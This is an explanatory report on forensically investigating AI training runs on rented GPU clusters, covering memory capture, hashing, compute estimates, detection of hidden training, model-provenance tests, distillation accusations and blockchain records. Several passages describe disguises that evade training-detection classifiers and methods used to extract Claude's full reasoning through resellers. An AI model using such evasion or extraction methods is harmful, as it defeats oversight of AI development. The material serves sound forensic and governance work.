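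### GPU memory

The 64 GPUs have 5.1 TB of memory (64 × 80 GB). The weights and optimiser state take up 98 GB, about 2% of that. The rest is duplicate copies, intermediate results and free space.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun call recovering GPU memory with current tools "largely aspirational" unless someone prepared for it before the incident. Part of the difficulty, according to Bowen and colleagues, is that tools that run as ordinary programs change a lot of main memory, and possibly the GPU memory they are trying to copy. For a 2015 forensics competition, Nvidia wrote a patch that copied GPU memory from inside the operating system's kernel, but it worked with only one driver version from that period.

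The other approach is to save the whole program with CRIU, the tool that copies running containers. Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues (2025), in *CRIUgpu*, added GPU support to it. On an Nvidia system, it works as follows:

1. The driver blocks new requests to the GPU and lets current work finish. If this takes more than ten seconds, the tool gives up and tries to put everything back as it was.
2. CRIU freezes the part of the program that runs on the ordinary processor.
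3. The driver copies the GPU's contents into main memory and releases the GPU.
4. CRIU writes everything to disk as one snapshot.

CRIUgpu's first step works only while the program is running. Freezing the container beforehand gains nothing, because CRIUgpu has to unfreeze it. Using Nvidia's tool without CRIU is riskier, because the rest of the program keeps running and may restart a GPU task that seems to have hung.

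In the researchers' tests, saving a training run of an 8-billion-weight model on one H100 took 77 seconds and produced a snapshot of about 56 GB. With a small model on A100s, the time rose from 13 seconds for one GPU to 26 for two and 55 for four. If time keeps growing in proportion to the data, a server with eight full H100s would need about 15 minutes:

640 GB ÷ (56 GB ÷ 77 s) ≈ 880 s

Step 3 could write up to 640 GB into main memory that was free, over whatever earlier programs had left there.

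The bigger problem is that the example run is one program spread over eight servers. When CRIUgpu appeared, Nvidia's tool did not support NCCL, the library that GPUs normally use to exchange data during training. Freezing one server would also leave the other seven waiting to exchange data with it. By default, PyTorch times out after about ten minutes of waiting, so a 15-minute copy of the first server could crash the program and clear the GPU memory of the other servers.

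The tools have improved since, but not enough. Nvidia's 2026 documentation page *Snapshotting GPU Workers* covers software that serves finished models. It lists single-GPU snapshots as supported with two serving programs, snapshots of several GPUs in one server as "highly experimental" at best, and snapshots across servers as work in progress. The worker must also start from a specially prepared container image, which a suspect is unlikely to have used.

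Even a successful copy would be awkward to use, because CRIUgpu can restore it only on a server with the same number and type of GPUs. Examiners could search the copy's raw bytes without restoring it, but would have few tools to interpret them.

After waiting for a checkpoint, the team in the example should therefore normally not try to capture GPU memory. Capturing it would add only the training since the last save, at most 133.5 minutes out of 19 days, or about 0.5% of the run. But if the program encrypts its checkpoints or sends them straight to an unknown address, GPU memory may hold the only readable copy of the weights, and the team might reasonably risk losing seven servers' memory to capture one server's.

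### Local disks, network disks and buckets

The fast disks inside a rented server normally survive a restart but not a stop. AWS encrypts them with keys that it destroys when the customer stops the server, so seizing the physical drives after that would recover nothing. Customers can't take snapshots of these disks, so the team has to copy the files from inside the running server. It should first list every file's name, size and timestamps, then copy scripts, settings and logs, then any checkpoints. It can copy training data last, especially if the data came from a public source.

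Network disks are separate from the server and keep their data when it stops. The provider can take a snapshot of a disk while it is in use. The snapshot shows the disk as it was when the snapshot began, even if copying takes an hour, but leaves out recent changes that the server has not yet written from memory to the disk.

Snapshots of different disks taken a minute apart may not match. Suppose each of eight servers saves its share of a checkpoint to its own network disk. If the team snapshots the disks one after another during a save, the first four snapshots could contain files from the old checkpoint and the last four files from the new one. Together they would form a model that never existed. A mismatch can also look like tampering. If the team snapshots the disk with the training log at 14:00 and the disk with the checkpoints at 14:01, the second snapshot may contain a checkpoint that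 isn't recorded in the log, and a defence lawyer could ask who put it there.

AWS can take matching snapshots of all the disks attached to one server, but that doesn't coordinate snapshots across eight servers. The simplest solution is to take them between checkpoint saves. Saving took less than 1% of training time on the cluster Lablup measured, so the team has about two hours between saves when the checkpoint files don't change. The team should still record when each snapshot started. Linux can also pause all writes to a disk for a few seconds while the snapshot starts, but a longer pause could stall the run.

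For storage buckets, the team should copy every version of each file, with its version number and upload time, into an account that the suspect can't access. An ordinary copy includes only the newest versions and gives them new dates. SWGDE warns that the creation date on a downloaded file may be the date of the download, so the original listing is itself evidence.

### When the copy is unreadable

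A snapshot of an encrypted disk is encrypted too. If the provider manages the encryption, the team needs permission to use the key as well as the snapshot. AWS doesn't allow a snapshot encrypted with the default key to be shared with another account, so the team first has to copy it under its own key. The team should use the evidence account to open one file from the snapshot before it releases the servers.

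If the developer encrypted the disk from inside the server, the provider doesn't have the key, so the team has to look for it in the copy of main memory. SWGDE advises investigators to consider collecting passwords, keys, access tokens and the devices used for two-step login, any of which they may need to read the data later.

Confidential computing is designed to prevent a cloud provider from reading the memory of a customer's server. The processor encrypts the memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so a provider that copies it from outside gets scrambled data. H100s can also work in this mode. In *Inquiry on Checkpointing on Confidential Computing*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a customer who tried to save GPU state in this mode got the error "operation not supported". The reply confirmed that the feature did not exist and explained that a malicious owner of the hardware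 could use it to move a customer's data to another machine.

An administrator who can log in to the server can still read memory from inside. If only the suspect can log in, the team has to rely on the provider's logs, telemetry and any unencrypted files in storage.

### Hashing terabytes

The team should hash every file when it collects it. For the 40 checkpoints in the bucket:

40 × 98 GB = 3,920 GB

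3,920 GB ÷ 1 GB per second = 3,920 seconds, or about 65 minutes

Eight machines working in parallel would need about eight minutes. Hashing the data during copying also avoids reading it twice. Storage services' checksums are often not a substitute, because many only catch accidental errors, and someone could make a different file with the same checksum.

The 40 checkpoints have 65 files each, or 2,600 in total. A hash list is a text file that records each file's path, size and hash on its own line. The investigator then hashes the list and writes the result in the notes. This one hash covers every file, much as an image manifest's hash covers the whole image. The list also lets an expert check one disputed file in seconds without reading the other 2,599.

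The hash of a memory copy shows only that the copy hasn't changed since the investigator made it. An expert can check a copied disk file against the original, but nobody can reread the server's memory as it was at the time of capture. Evidence that the memory copy was accurate therefore has to come from the capture tool and the investigator's notes.

Sampling is hard to defend when the full job takes an hour. It becomes reasonable for much larger collections, such as a petabyte of training data in a million files, which would take more than 11 days to hash at the same speed. Suppose an examiner picks 300 files at random and all of them match a public dataset. If 1% of the collection were different, the chance of missing every different file would be:

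0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

The examiner can therefore be about 95% confident that less than 1% of the files differ. But the chance that the sample includes one particular stolen file is only 300 in a million. Sampling can show what a dataset mostly consists of, but it is nearly useless for showing that something isn't in it. The examiner should choose the sampling method before looking at the data, report it, and keep the whole collection available for the defence to test.

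### What the standards leave out

| Guidance | Useful for a running cluster | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27037 (2012) | Copying from live systems; partial copies when a system is too large or too important to stop | GPU memory; one program spread over many servers |
| NIST SP 800-86 (2006) | Which live data to collect before shutdown; weighing containment against evidence | Rented servers; GPU memory; checkpoints |
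| NIST SP 800-201 (2024) | Designing cloud systems so that evidence will be available | Step-by-step capture |
| SWGDE (2025) | Legal authority; secrecy; dealing with providers; hashing | Live memory; GPUs |

The first hours described above follow these four documents fairly closely, but none of the documents has a procedure for freezing eight servers that depend on one another, or for deciding whether a recent checkpoint is a good enough substitute for GPU memory. Dehghantanha and Homayoun, who considered the ISO standard and SP 800-86 among others, conclude that the older models remain relevant but need extensions for evidence such as weights and checkpoints. They propose a new workflow, but nobody has yet tested it on a range of real investigations.

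Investigators of a GPU cluster will therefore have to improvise. Under ISO/IEC 27037, they should be able to justify their choices, so their notes, preferably written the same day, should explain why they waited for a checkpoint and did not capture data from the GPUs.

### The EU limit on altering a system

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market, such as certain hiring tools, to investigate after reporting a serious incident. The provider must tell the authorities what it plans to do before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission (2025) notes in draft guidance that general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate reporting duty under Article 55.

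Article 73 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but *Article 113*, as amended that summer, postpones the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, accordingly says that the incident duty will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duty would not have restricted anyone in September 2026, and the unfinished model in the example was not on the market anyway.

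The limit could matter in a later case if a company built stolen weights into a hiring tool that then broke discrimination law. Taking a disk snapshot would not alter the tool, but replacing the model or wiping the server could, so the company would have to inform the authority before doing either. Article 73 lets a provider submit an incomplete report at first and finish it later.

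## How can investigators show that the machines trained a model, and which one?

Investigators can use simple arithmetic to check whether the GPU bill fits a particular model, and telemetry to help distinguish training from other work. If the charge involves stolen weights or distillation, they also have to trace the model's origin, which is usually harder.

### From GPU-hours to a model

The invoice in the example is for 29,184 GPU-hours. A training program reaches only part of an H100's peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, because the chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Large runs commonly reach 30–50%. At 40%, the total is:

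29,184 × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 4.16 × 10²² FLOP

A separate estimate gave 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, using the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per weight per token. About two of the six (a multiplication and an addition) go to making the prediction, and about four go to calculating how each weight should change. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses the same rule, C = 6ND, where C is the total FLOP, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens.

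The two estimates differ by only 1%, which sounds impressive until one changes the 40%:

| Share of peak speed | Total FLOP | Tokens for a model with 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.1 × 10²² | 0.49 trillion |
| 30% | 3.1 × 10²² | 0.74 trillion |
| 40% | 4.2 × 10²² | 0.99 trillion |
| 50% | 5.2 × 10²² | 1.24 trillion |
| 60% | 6.2 × 10²² | 1.48 trillion |

Investigators do better to find the number of weights and tokens in other records and then check what GPU speed they imply, because choosing the percentage of peak speed that gives the right answer shows nothing. A 98 GB checkpoint at 14 bytes per weight points to seven billion weights, and a container log with 250,000 steps of four million tokens each points to one trillion tokens. Training a model of that size on that many tokens would require 40.4% of the GPUs' peak speed, which is normal.

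The same calculation helps rule out false claims about the model. Suppose the suspect says that the GPUs trained a model with only one billion weights on the same data. That would take 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the GPUs would have averaged less than 6% of their peak speed. Either the code was very inefficient or the GPUs were doing something else as well. If a prosecutor alleges a model with 70 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens, the GPUs would have had to run at four times their peak speed. Switching to 8-bit numbers would not be enough, because it only doubles an H100's peak speed.

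Investigators should not put the "GPU use" figure from telemetry into this formula, because it normally measures how much of the time the GPU was doing any work, not how close it came to its top speed. On Lablup's cluster, the figure was above 99%.

A good match is consistent with training the alleged model but doesn't prove it. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 100 billion tokens takes the same 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes about two operations per weight per token, so processing three trillion tokens with a seven-billion-weight model would also fit. A physics simulation that took 19 days might fit too.

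### Why training has a rhythm

When many GPUs train one model, they exchange their results in every step before updating the weights. None can begin the next step until the slowest has finished, so they speed up and slow down together.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes how power use during training drops by about 30% when the GPUs switch from computing to exchanging results, typically about once a second. A service that answers users' questions has no such regular cycle, because requests arrive at random and the program keeps adding and removing them as it works.

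The rhythm exists even on one GPU, though it is fainter because there is no exchange with other chips. The most recognisable part there is a brief dip in power when the program updates the weights, because this step mostly moves numbers in and out of memory.

### Recognising training from outside

Telemetry is the most practical source, since many cloud providers already collect it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine standard counters once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, on nine types of Nvidia GPU. Their 1,404 runs included training, inference, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. They used the readings to build a classifier that separates training from everything else, and it was right on 98.2% of the runs it had not learned from.

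The researchers then tried to evade the classifier. Over five rounds they developed 20 families of disguise, such as slowing the chips down or mixing training with inference, and after each round they retrained the classifier on the new disguises. In the last round the evader could study the classifier's internals. One disguise was to run a copy of the classifier and train only while the copy estimated the chance of training at below 30%. When tested on a disguise from this round that it had not been trained on, the retrained classifier detected 43–87% of the training. Training spread over several GPUs was much harder to hide, with at least 99.6% detected, but the largest setup tested was eight GPUs in one server, not 64 GPUs across eight servers.

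Old telemetry may be too sparse for this method. Lablup's system stored a reading every 30 seconds, which would give the classifier one reading instead of the 30 it uses. A suspect who controls the machine's software could also fake the counters or replay readings from a legitimate job.

A sensor on the power cable avoids the problem of faked counters. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the cables of one H200 GPU and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

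Another 680 recordings were of training disguised in one of four ways. Diluted LoRA was the hardest to catch. LoRA is fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, and the operator dilutes it by mixing in a lot of inference. The classifier caught diluted LoRA 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that detects the power dip during updates raised that to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

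Every training recording in the study included at least one complete update. In the example run, each step takes 6.6 seconds, so a five-second recording would miss the update about a quarter of the time. An investigator would therefore need longer recordings.

Kimpson and colleagues looked for training in the power supply of a whole data centre. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
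2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power swings at each frequency, relative to the typical frequency in that frame.
3. Find the path through the frames that stays on strong frequencies while changing frequency as little as possible.
4. Average the score along the path, and raise an alarm if it is above a level that only 1% of recordings without a large training run exceed.

The third step allows for a rhythm that drifts, for example when a GPU overheats. In a simulation with moderate drift, a simpler test that looked for one fixed frequency detected 23% of the training, while the new method detected all of it. Under the most extreme drift, the new method detected 96%.

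These figures come from simulated power readings, because data-centre operators rarely publish real ones. The simulated training run made up 90% of the AI load. A meter at the entrance would barely register the example run, which is less than 0.1% of a large data centre's load. A meter on the right racks might detect it, but the method covers cycles lasting about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so somebody would have to extend that range to include this run. The meter must also take at least two readings a second, which rules out the half-hourly figures that electricity suppliers keep for billing.

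| Study | Measurement | Data | Ordinary training | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine GPU counters | 1,404 runs | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in one GPU's cables | 1,610 recordings | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a data centre | Simulated | At least 96% detected, at 1% false alarms | 27% of five-minute periods; 87% of runs within a day |

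The last disguise in the table varies the amount of data in each step. It doesn't slow the GPUs down, but in a small real training run, a model trained this way needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality.

A classifier can do much worse outside the laboratory that built it. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp. The one trained on examples of disguised training wrongly flagged every recording of a model reading prompts. The other, trained without such examples, flagged only 2.4% of those recordings but completely missed one run in which training and inference shared the GPU. Kimpson used the same type of GPU but different measuring equipment and models. An expert who quotes the 97% figure in court should expect to be asked whether anyone has checked it on the defendant's machines.

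Kimpson's own method learns what the operator's declared work looks like and flags everything else, whether or not it is training. It flagged at least 99.9% of recordings of hidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. It also flagged non-AI work and a test run that calculated updates and then discarded them, so no model was trained. An alarm therefore justifies inspecting the machine but doesn't prove that it trained a model.

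The operator can also spoil the method by training while the inspector records the "innocent" baseline. In one test, 90 seconds of training in the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm level completely hid the most difficult case.

All of these methods require measurements taken during training. In the example, investigators arrive 75 days later, so they have only whatever telemetry the provider saved.

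### What an alarm means for one suspect

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognised 98.90% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Suppose a cloud provider runs it on 10,000 customers who say that they only do inference, and that ten of them are secretly training models:

True alarms: 10 × 0.9890 ≈ 9.9

False alarms: 9,990 × 0.0306 ≈ 305.7

Chance that a flagged customer is training: 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 305.7) ≈ 3.1%

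So about 31 of every 32 flagged customers would be innocent. In the researchers' own tests, 97.4% of the alarms were correct, largely because 62% of their runs were training. The meaning of an alarm depends heavily on how common hidden training is in the group that somebody tests:

| Customers who are secretly training | Chance that a flagged customer is one of them |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.1% |
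| 1 in 100 | 25% |
| 1 in 10 | 78% |
| 1 in 2 | 97% |

An alarm multiplies the odds of training by about 32 (0.9890 ÷ 0.0306). This is quite good evidence if the police already had other reasons to suspect the account, but poor evidence if they found it by scanning everybody. Prosecutors should therefore explain how the police came to suspect the account.

A second alarm would multiply the odds by 32 again and raise the 3.1% to 51%, but only if the two tests go wrong for unrelated reasons. If a customer's inference job looks like training, a hundred readings of it could all be false alarms. Evidence of a different kind, such as 98 GB of files that appear in storage every 133.5 minutes, adds more than repeated readings do.

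The lack of an alarm proves little if the customer may have tried to hide the training. If the classifier detects only 43% of training runs disguised in a certain way, the lack of an alarm lowers the odds that such a run took place by about 40%. Even a correct alarm shows only that the customer trained some model, which is usually legal.

### When the run is spread over several sites

A developer can divide a training run among several clouds so that no provider sees all of it. Ordinary training needs very fast connections between GPUs, but a family of methods called DiLoCo works with much slower ones. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then the sites exchange and average their changes.

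Rahman simulated such runs over 100-megabit internet connections, which are thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre. In the simulation, two sites with 16 H100s each could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, about 24 times the size of the example, within two years. He warns that investigators who find one site may be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger run.

Suppose the developer in the example had used four providers, with 16 GPUs at each. Each provider would have billed 7,296 GPU-hours and run about 10²² FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that classifiers become less accurate when developers split training among providers, and that one provider's billing data doesn't cover the others. But each site would still be running a training job, with its own checkpoints, container logs and rhythm of activity. Investigators would mainly lack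 the total compute figure and proof that the four jobs had a common purpose.

Network records could supply that link. If the sites exchange changes every 19 steps, as in several of Rahman's simulations, they do so about every 125 seconds. Compressing 14 GB of changes by a factor of 150, which Rahman takes from a real distributed run, leaves about 93 MB:

250,000 steps ÷ 19 ≈ 13,158 exchanges

13,158 × 93 MB ≈ 1.2 TB sent from each site

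If four data centres sent out equal-sized bursts of data at the same moments 13,000 times, it would be very hard to explain as a coincidence. But investigators would need flow logs with accurate timestamps from all four, and customers often leave flow logging off. The developer could also avoid bursts by spreading each exchange over time, or send everything through a relay so that the sites never contacted each other directly.

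The weights can also link the sites. In the basic form of DiLoCo, every site holds a full copy of the model, and the copies should be identical or nearly so just after an exchange, so investigators can compare checkpoints recovered from two sites. In some other arrangements, each site holds only certain layers, and the layers from different sites should fit together into one model.

Adding up the GPU-hours from all the sites gives the computing the developer paid for, but overstates how much of it was useful for training. In Rahman's simulations, distributed training wasted about 20% of the computing with two sites and 85% with 625.

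### Connecting the run to a model file

A hash can't link weights on a suspect's memory stick to the training run if somebody saved them in another format. An expert should then compare the weights with those in the run's checkpoint. If the weights on the stick came from that checkpoint and nobody trained them further, rounding the checkpoint's 32-bit weights to 16 bits should reproduce all seven billion of them.

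An expert can also repeat part of the run. In the example, the program took about 1,220 steps between two checkpoints. With the code, the training data and the earlier checkpoint, the expert could rerun those steps on 64 GPUs in 133.5 minutes, for about $285, and check whether the result is close to the later checkpoint. It will rarely match exactly, because GPUs can add numbers in a slightly different order each time and the rounding errors build up. So the expert needs to repeat the test to measure how much reruns normally differ, and to try different data as a control. If the result is close to the later checkpoint by that measure, it is strong evidence that this code and this data produced this model.

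### Did one model come from another?

If a thief trains a stolen model further, nearly every weight changes, so neither hashes nor exact comparison will match it to the original. Statistical tests can still show whether two models share an origin.

A language model's weights start as random numbers. Each layer contains thousands of internal units, and their order has no effect on what the model does. If two developers start training separately, unit 5 in one model would resemble unit 5 in the other only by chance. Fine-tuning changes the weights but normally leaves the units in the same places, so the units in a fine-tuned copy still line up with those in the original.

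To test this, an expert measures how similar the two models are, unit by unit. The expert then makes many copies of one model with the units in random order and measures the similarity again:

p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar as the original) ÷ (1 + number of shuffled copies)

If none of 999 shuffled copies is as similar as the original, p is 0.001. Independent models would have at most a one in a thousand chance of producing a result that low. This holds even if both developers trained on the same data, which matters because most language models are trained on much the same web pages.

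Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, applied tests of this kind to all 210 pairs of 21 public models and correctly identified every related pair. A thief can defeat the simple version by shuffling the model's units, which doesn't change how the model works. The researchers designed another test to deal with this. It pairs up units by how they respond to the same text, then checks whether different parts of the layer produce the same pairing. This test has no exact false-positive rate, although it behaved as if it did in their experiments. They also used it to identify which parts of one of Meta's Llama models had gone into a smaller one.

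An expert who compares a suspect's model with many others should report every comparison. With a threshold of p = 0.01, 210 pairs of unrelated models would produce about two false matches.

A true match can also have an innocent explanation. If the victim and the suspect both started from the same public model, their models will test as related, so the expert has to check whether the suspect's model is closer to the victim's than to the public one. The test doesn't show who copied whom, so investigators still need dates from checkpoints, trackers and data-access logs.

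### Planted marks

Owners can make theft easier to prove by training a model to give odd answers to secret questions. Suppose a company plants ten questions, each with a random number between 1 and 1,000 as its answer, and a suspect's model gets four of them right. The chance of an unrelated model doing at least that well by guessing is about:

210 × (1/1,000)⁴ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰

Here 210 is the number of ways to choose four questions from ten. The calculation assumes that the company chose the numbers at random and that an unrelated model is no more likely to pick one number than another. Models tend to pick some numbers more often than others, so the expert should also put the questions to several unrelated models.

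The company needs to prove that it chose the questions before the dispute. It can write them in a file and give the file's hash to a third party before releasing the model. It can also plant different questions in each contractor's copy, which may show whose copy leaked. Further training can weaken or erase the marks, so a failed test doesn't clear a suspect.

### Signs of distillation

A developer who distils a model copies only its answers and can train the new model from new random weights, so an independence test will correctly show that the two models' weights are unrelated. Investigators have to examine the new model's output, its training data and who collected that data.

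Similar writing is weak evidence that one model was trained on another's output. A model may produce another's characteristic phrases, or even identify itself as the other model, because its training data included web pages full of chatbot answers. Watermarks allow a stricter test. With one common kind, the provider's software uses a secret key to sort possible next words into two groups and slightly favours one group. Readers don't notice this preference, but a model trained on the text can pick it up.

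Suppose the key puts half of all words in the favoured group at each point. In 10,000 words from an unrelated model, about 5,000 should be favoured ones, with a standard deviation of 50. A count of 5,300 is six standard deviations above that, and a count that high would happen by chance about once in a billion tests. The expert has to remove repeated passages first, or they would be counting the same coincidence many times.

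*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that an expert who has the suspect model's weights can detect training on watermarked text. The chance of a false positive was below 1 in 100,000, even when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark. The method works only if the provider was watermarking its answers at the time. It also can't show how the developer got those answers, some of which may have come from public web pages.

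### Anthropic's accusations, and the replies

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI developers of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic calls such a campaign "illicit" if it is large, covert and meant to copy the model's abilities. Most of the requests came through resellers that had opened accounts with false identities, stolen cards or stolen access keys.

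| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Method, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | Over 151 million | Added a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning, then turned the answers into training data |
| Moonshot | May–July | Over 23 million | Secretly passed its own customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the answers |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Passed on selected customers' requests and extracted Claude's reasoning |
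| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Used Claude to clean up reasoning that it had already captured |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' conversations through Claude |
| SenseTime | No total | No total | Bought conversations with Claude from data vendors |
| MiniMax | No total | No total | Sold access to Claude through a shell company |

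The number of requests per account can be revealing or misleading. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly three million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about one per account every 100 seconds around the clock. Moonshot, by contrast, relayed almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six a day from each. Nobody looking at one of those accounts alone would have noticed anything odd, so Anthropic had to connect them.

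The contents of the requests are better evidence of purpose. Claude normally returns a summary of its reasoning, with a coded reference to the full version. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and, in new sessions, got Claude to turn them back into the full text. It is hard to think of an ordinary use for that. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs, so Anthropic's own records may contain part of the plan.

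To prove distillation in court, a prosecutor would have to show that the accounts sent the requests, that the named company controlled the accounts, that it kept the answers, and that it trained a particular model on them. Anthropic's records should be enough to prove the first point. Anthropic says it attributes the campaigns to the companies with high confidence, but an outsider can't check this from the totals and descriptions it has published. Some accounts in one of Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a prosecutor couldn't assume that only one company used each account.

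The evidence is weakest on training. Anthropic states that Alibaba used the answers to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models, but it doesn't report any tests of those models or the other developers' models.

The figures for Alibaba have also changed a lot. In June, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told US senators about nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. The September figure is 151 million for May to July. Even at the peak rate of three million a day, the extra 122 million would have taken about 41 days. Anthropic probably linked more accounts to Alibaba after June, which is normal in an investigation, but a defence lawyer would want to know what changed.

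The US government has made similar claims. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported in July that the White House official Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that some researchers said the evidence was missing and some pointed to the technical innovations in Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. Anthropic's later report supports the general accusation against Moonshot more than Kratsios's specific one, because the requests it describes went mostly to Claude Opus, a different model, and it doesn't show what went into Kimi K3.

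On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory about Chinese distillation campaigns. According to Executive Gov, it names six companies and lists signs that can help a developer tell whether somebody is distilling its model. All of them except StepFun are also on Anthropic's list.

China's commerce ministry called the advisory's claims groundless the next day, the state-run *Global Times* reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The ministry said developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and accused the United States of a double standard. The article added that the advisory gave no evidence. In June, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) had quoted a similar view from Tian Feng, the former head of a research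 institute at SenseTime, a company Anthropic has since accused too. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment.

The ministry is right that distillation is a standard technique, and US trade-secret law may not cover it. But the alleged use of false identities and stolen cards could support a fraud charge even if nobody trained a model on the answers.

Testing an accused company's model through its website can also mislead. If Moonshot passed customers' requests to Claude, an expert who questioned "Kimi" on Moonshot's website might have been testing Claude itself, which would make the two models look identical. Testing a copy of Kimi's weights avoids this problem. The best evidence would probably be the company's training data. If it contains long answers that match Anthropic's records word for word, along with the dates they were saved, a court would have little need for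 a statistical test.

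## What can blockchain records prove?

A blockchain is a public ledger, with identical copies kept on many computers. The network collects users' transactions into blocks, and each block contains the hash of the one before it, so nobody can alter an old entry without detection. AWS chains its digest files similarly, but it alone writes them, and no single company controls a large public blockchain.

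The ledger identifies users only by address, a long string of letters and numbers. Spending the coins at an address requires its private key, which works like a password. Bitcoin transactions are therefore "both uniquely anonymous and uniquely public", as the US judge Randolph Moss put it in a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024) on tracing software.

Most developers pay for computing by card or invoice, which leaves no record on a blockchain. But some GPU sellers accept cryptocurrency. Decentralised markets also match customers with GPU owners and record each lease on a blockchain, while training networks record what each participant contributed and pay them in digital tokens.

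### Leases and training records

Akash is a decentralised market for computing. A customer publishes an order that lists the processors, memory and GPUs they want, providers bid for it, and the customer accepts a bid. The container image, start command and settings are in a separate file, the deployment manifest, which the customer sends directly to the provider. The ledger holds only a hash of the manifest.

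Templar is a training network built on a blockchain called Bittensor. Its participants trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion weights, in what Rahman identifies as the largest published run to use DiLoCo, the method for training over slow connections. The run took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 11 times as much as the example run. Each participant uploaded compressed model updates to their own cloud storage, and other participants, called validators, downloaded and scored them.

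| Network | On the ledger | Off the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Akash | Addresses of customer and provider; hardware requested; price; payments; start and end of the lease; hash of the deployment manifest | The manifest itself; data; container logs; network traffic |
| Templar | Participants' public keys; validators' scores; token rewards; location of each participant's storage, with a read-only key | Updates; training data; code; the model |

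An Akash lease has a price per block, so anyone can work out the bill. If blocks came every six seconds and somebody had rented the 64 GPUs in the example this way:

19 days × 86,400 seconds ÷ 6 = 273,600 blocks

273,600 × $0.2133 ≈ $58,400

The lease proves that somebody reserved and paid for the hardware, but not what they ran on it. If investigators find a manifest on a suspect's laptop, they can compute its hash with Akash's own software and compare it with the hash on the ledger. A match shows that the file was the manifest for that lease. If the manifest names the image only as "trainer:latest", investigators still have to find out which image that was.

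Templar's records are more direct evidence of training. Regular good scores show that whoever held a certain key kept submitting updates that the validators found useful. (Bittensor calls these scores "weights", but they are not the model's weights.) The scores don't show which GPUs did the work or who owned them. Investigators who find one site could link it to the larger run if a private key on a disk there matched a registered participant. But a developer who wants to hide a run has little reason to register it on a public ledger.

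### Following one payment

Suppose the person behind the example run paid a GPU seller in bitcoin. At an invented price of $100,000 per bitcoin, the bill of $58,368 comes to 0.58368 BTC.

A Bitcoin wallet holds separate amounts from earlier payments, and a transaction has to spend each amount it uses in full, like a banknote. The sender gets the remainder back as change, normally at a new address.

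| Transaction | Coins spent | Where they went | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The exchange's | 0.40 to A1 | Separate |
| 2 | The exchange's | 0.30 to A2 | Separate |
| 3 | 0.40 from A1 and 0.30 from A2 | 0.60 to B1; 0.0999 to A3 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.60 from B1 | 0.58368 to S1; 0.01622 to B2 | 0.0001 |

The suspect has wallet A on a phone and wallet B on a laptop, and S1 belongs to the seller. An investigator who starts with only the ledger doesn't know any of this.

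Transactions 1 and 2 are withdrawals from an exchange, a company that swaps ordinary money for cryptocurrency. The ledger shows coins leaving the exchange's pool, often in the same transaction as other customers' withdrawals. Only the exchange can say which customer requested each withdrawal.

Transaction 3 spends coins from A1 and A2 together, so the same person probably controls both. One of its two outputs, 0.60, looks like an amount somebody chose, which suggests that B1 received the payment and A3 received the change.

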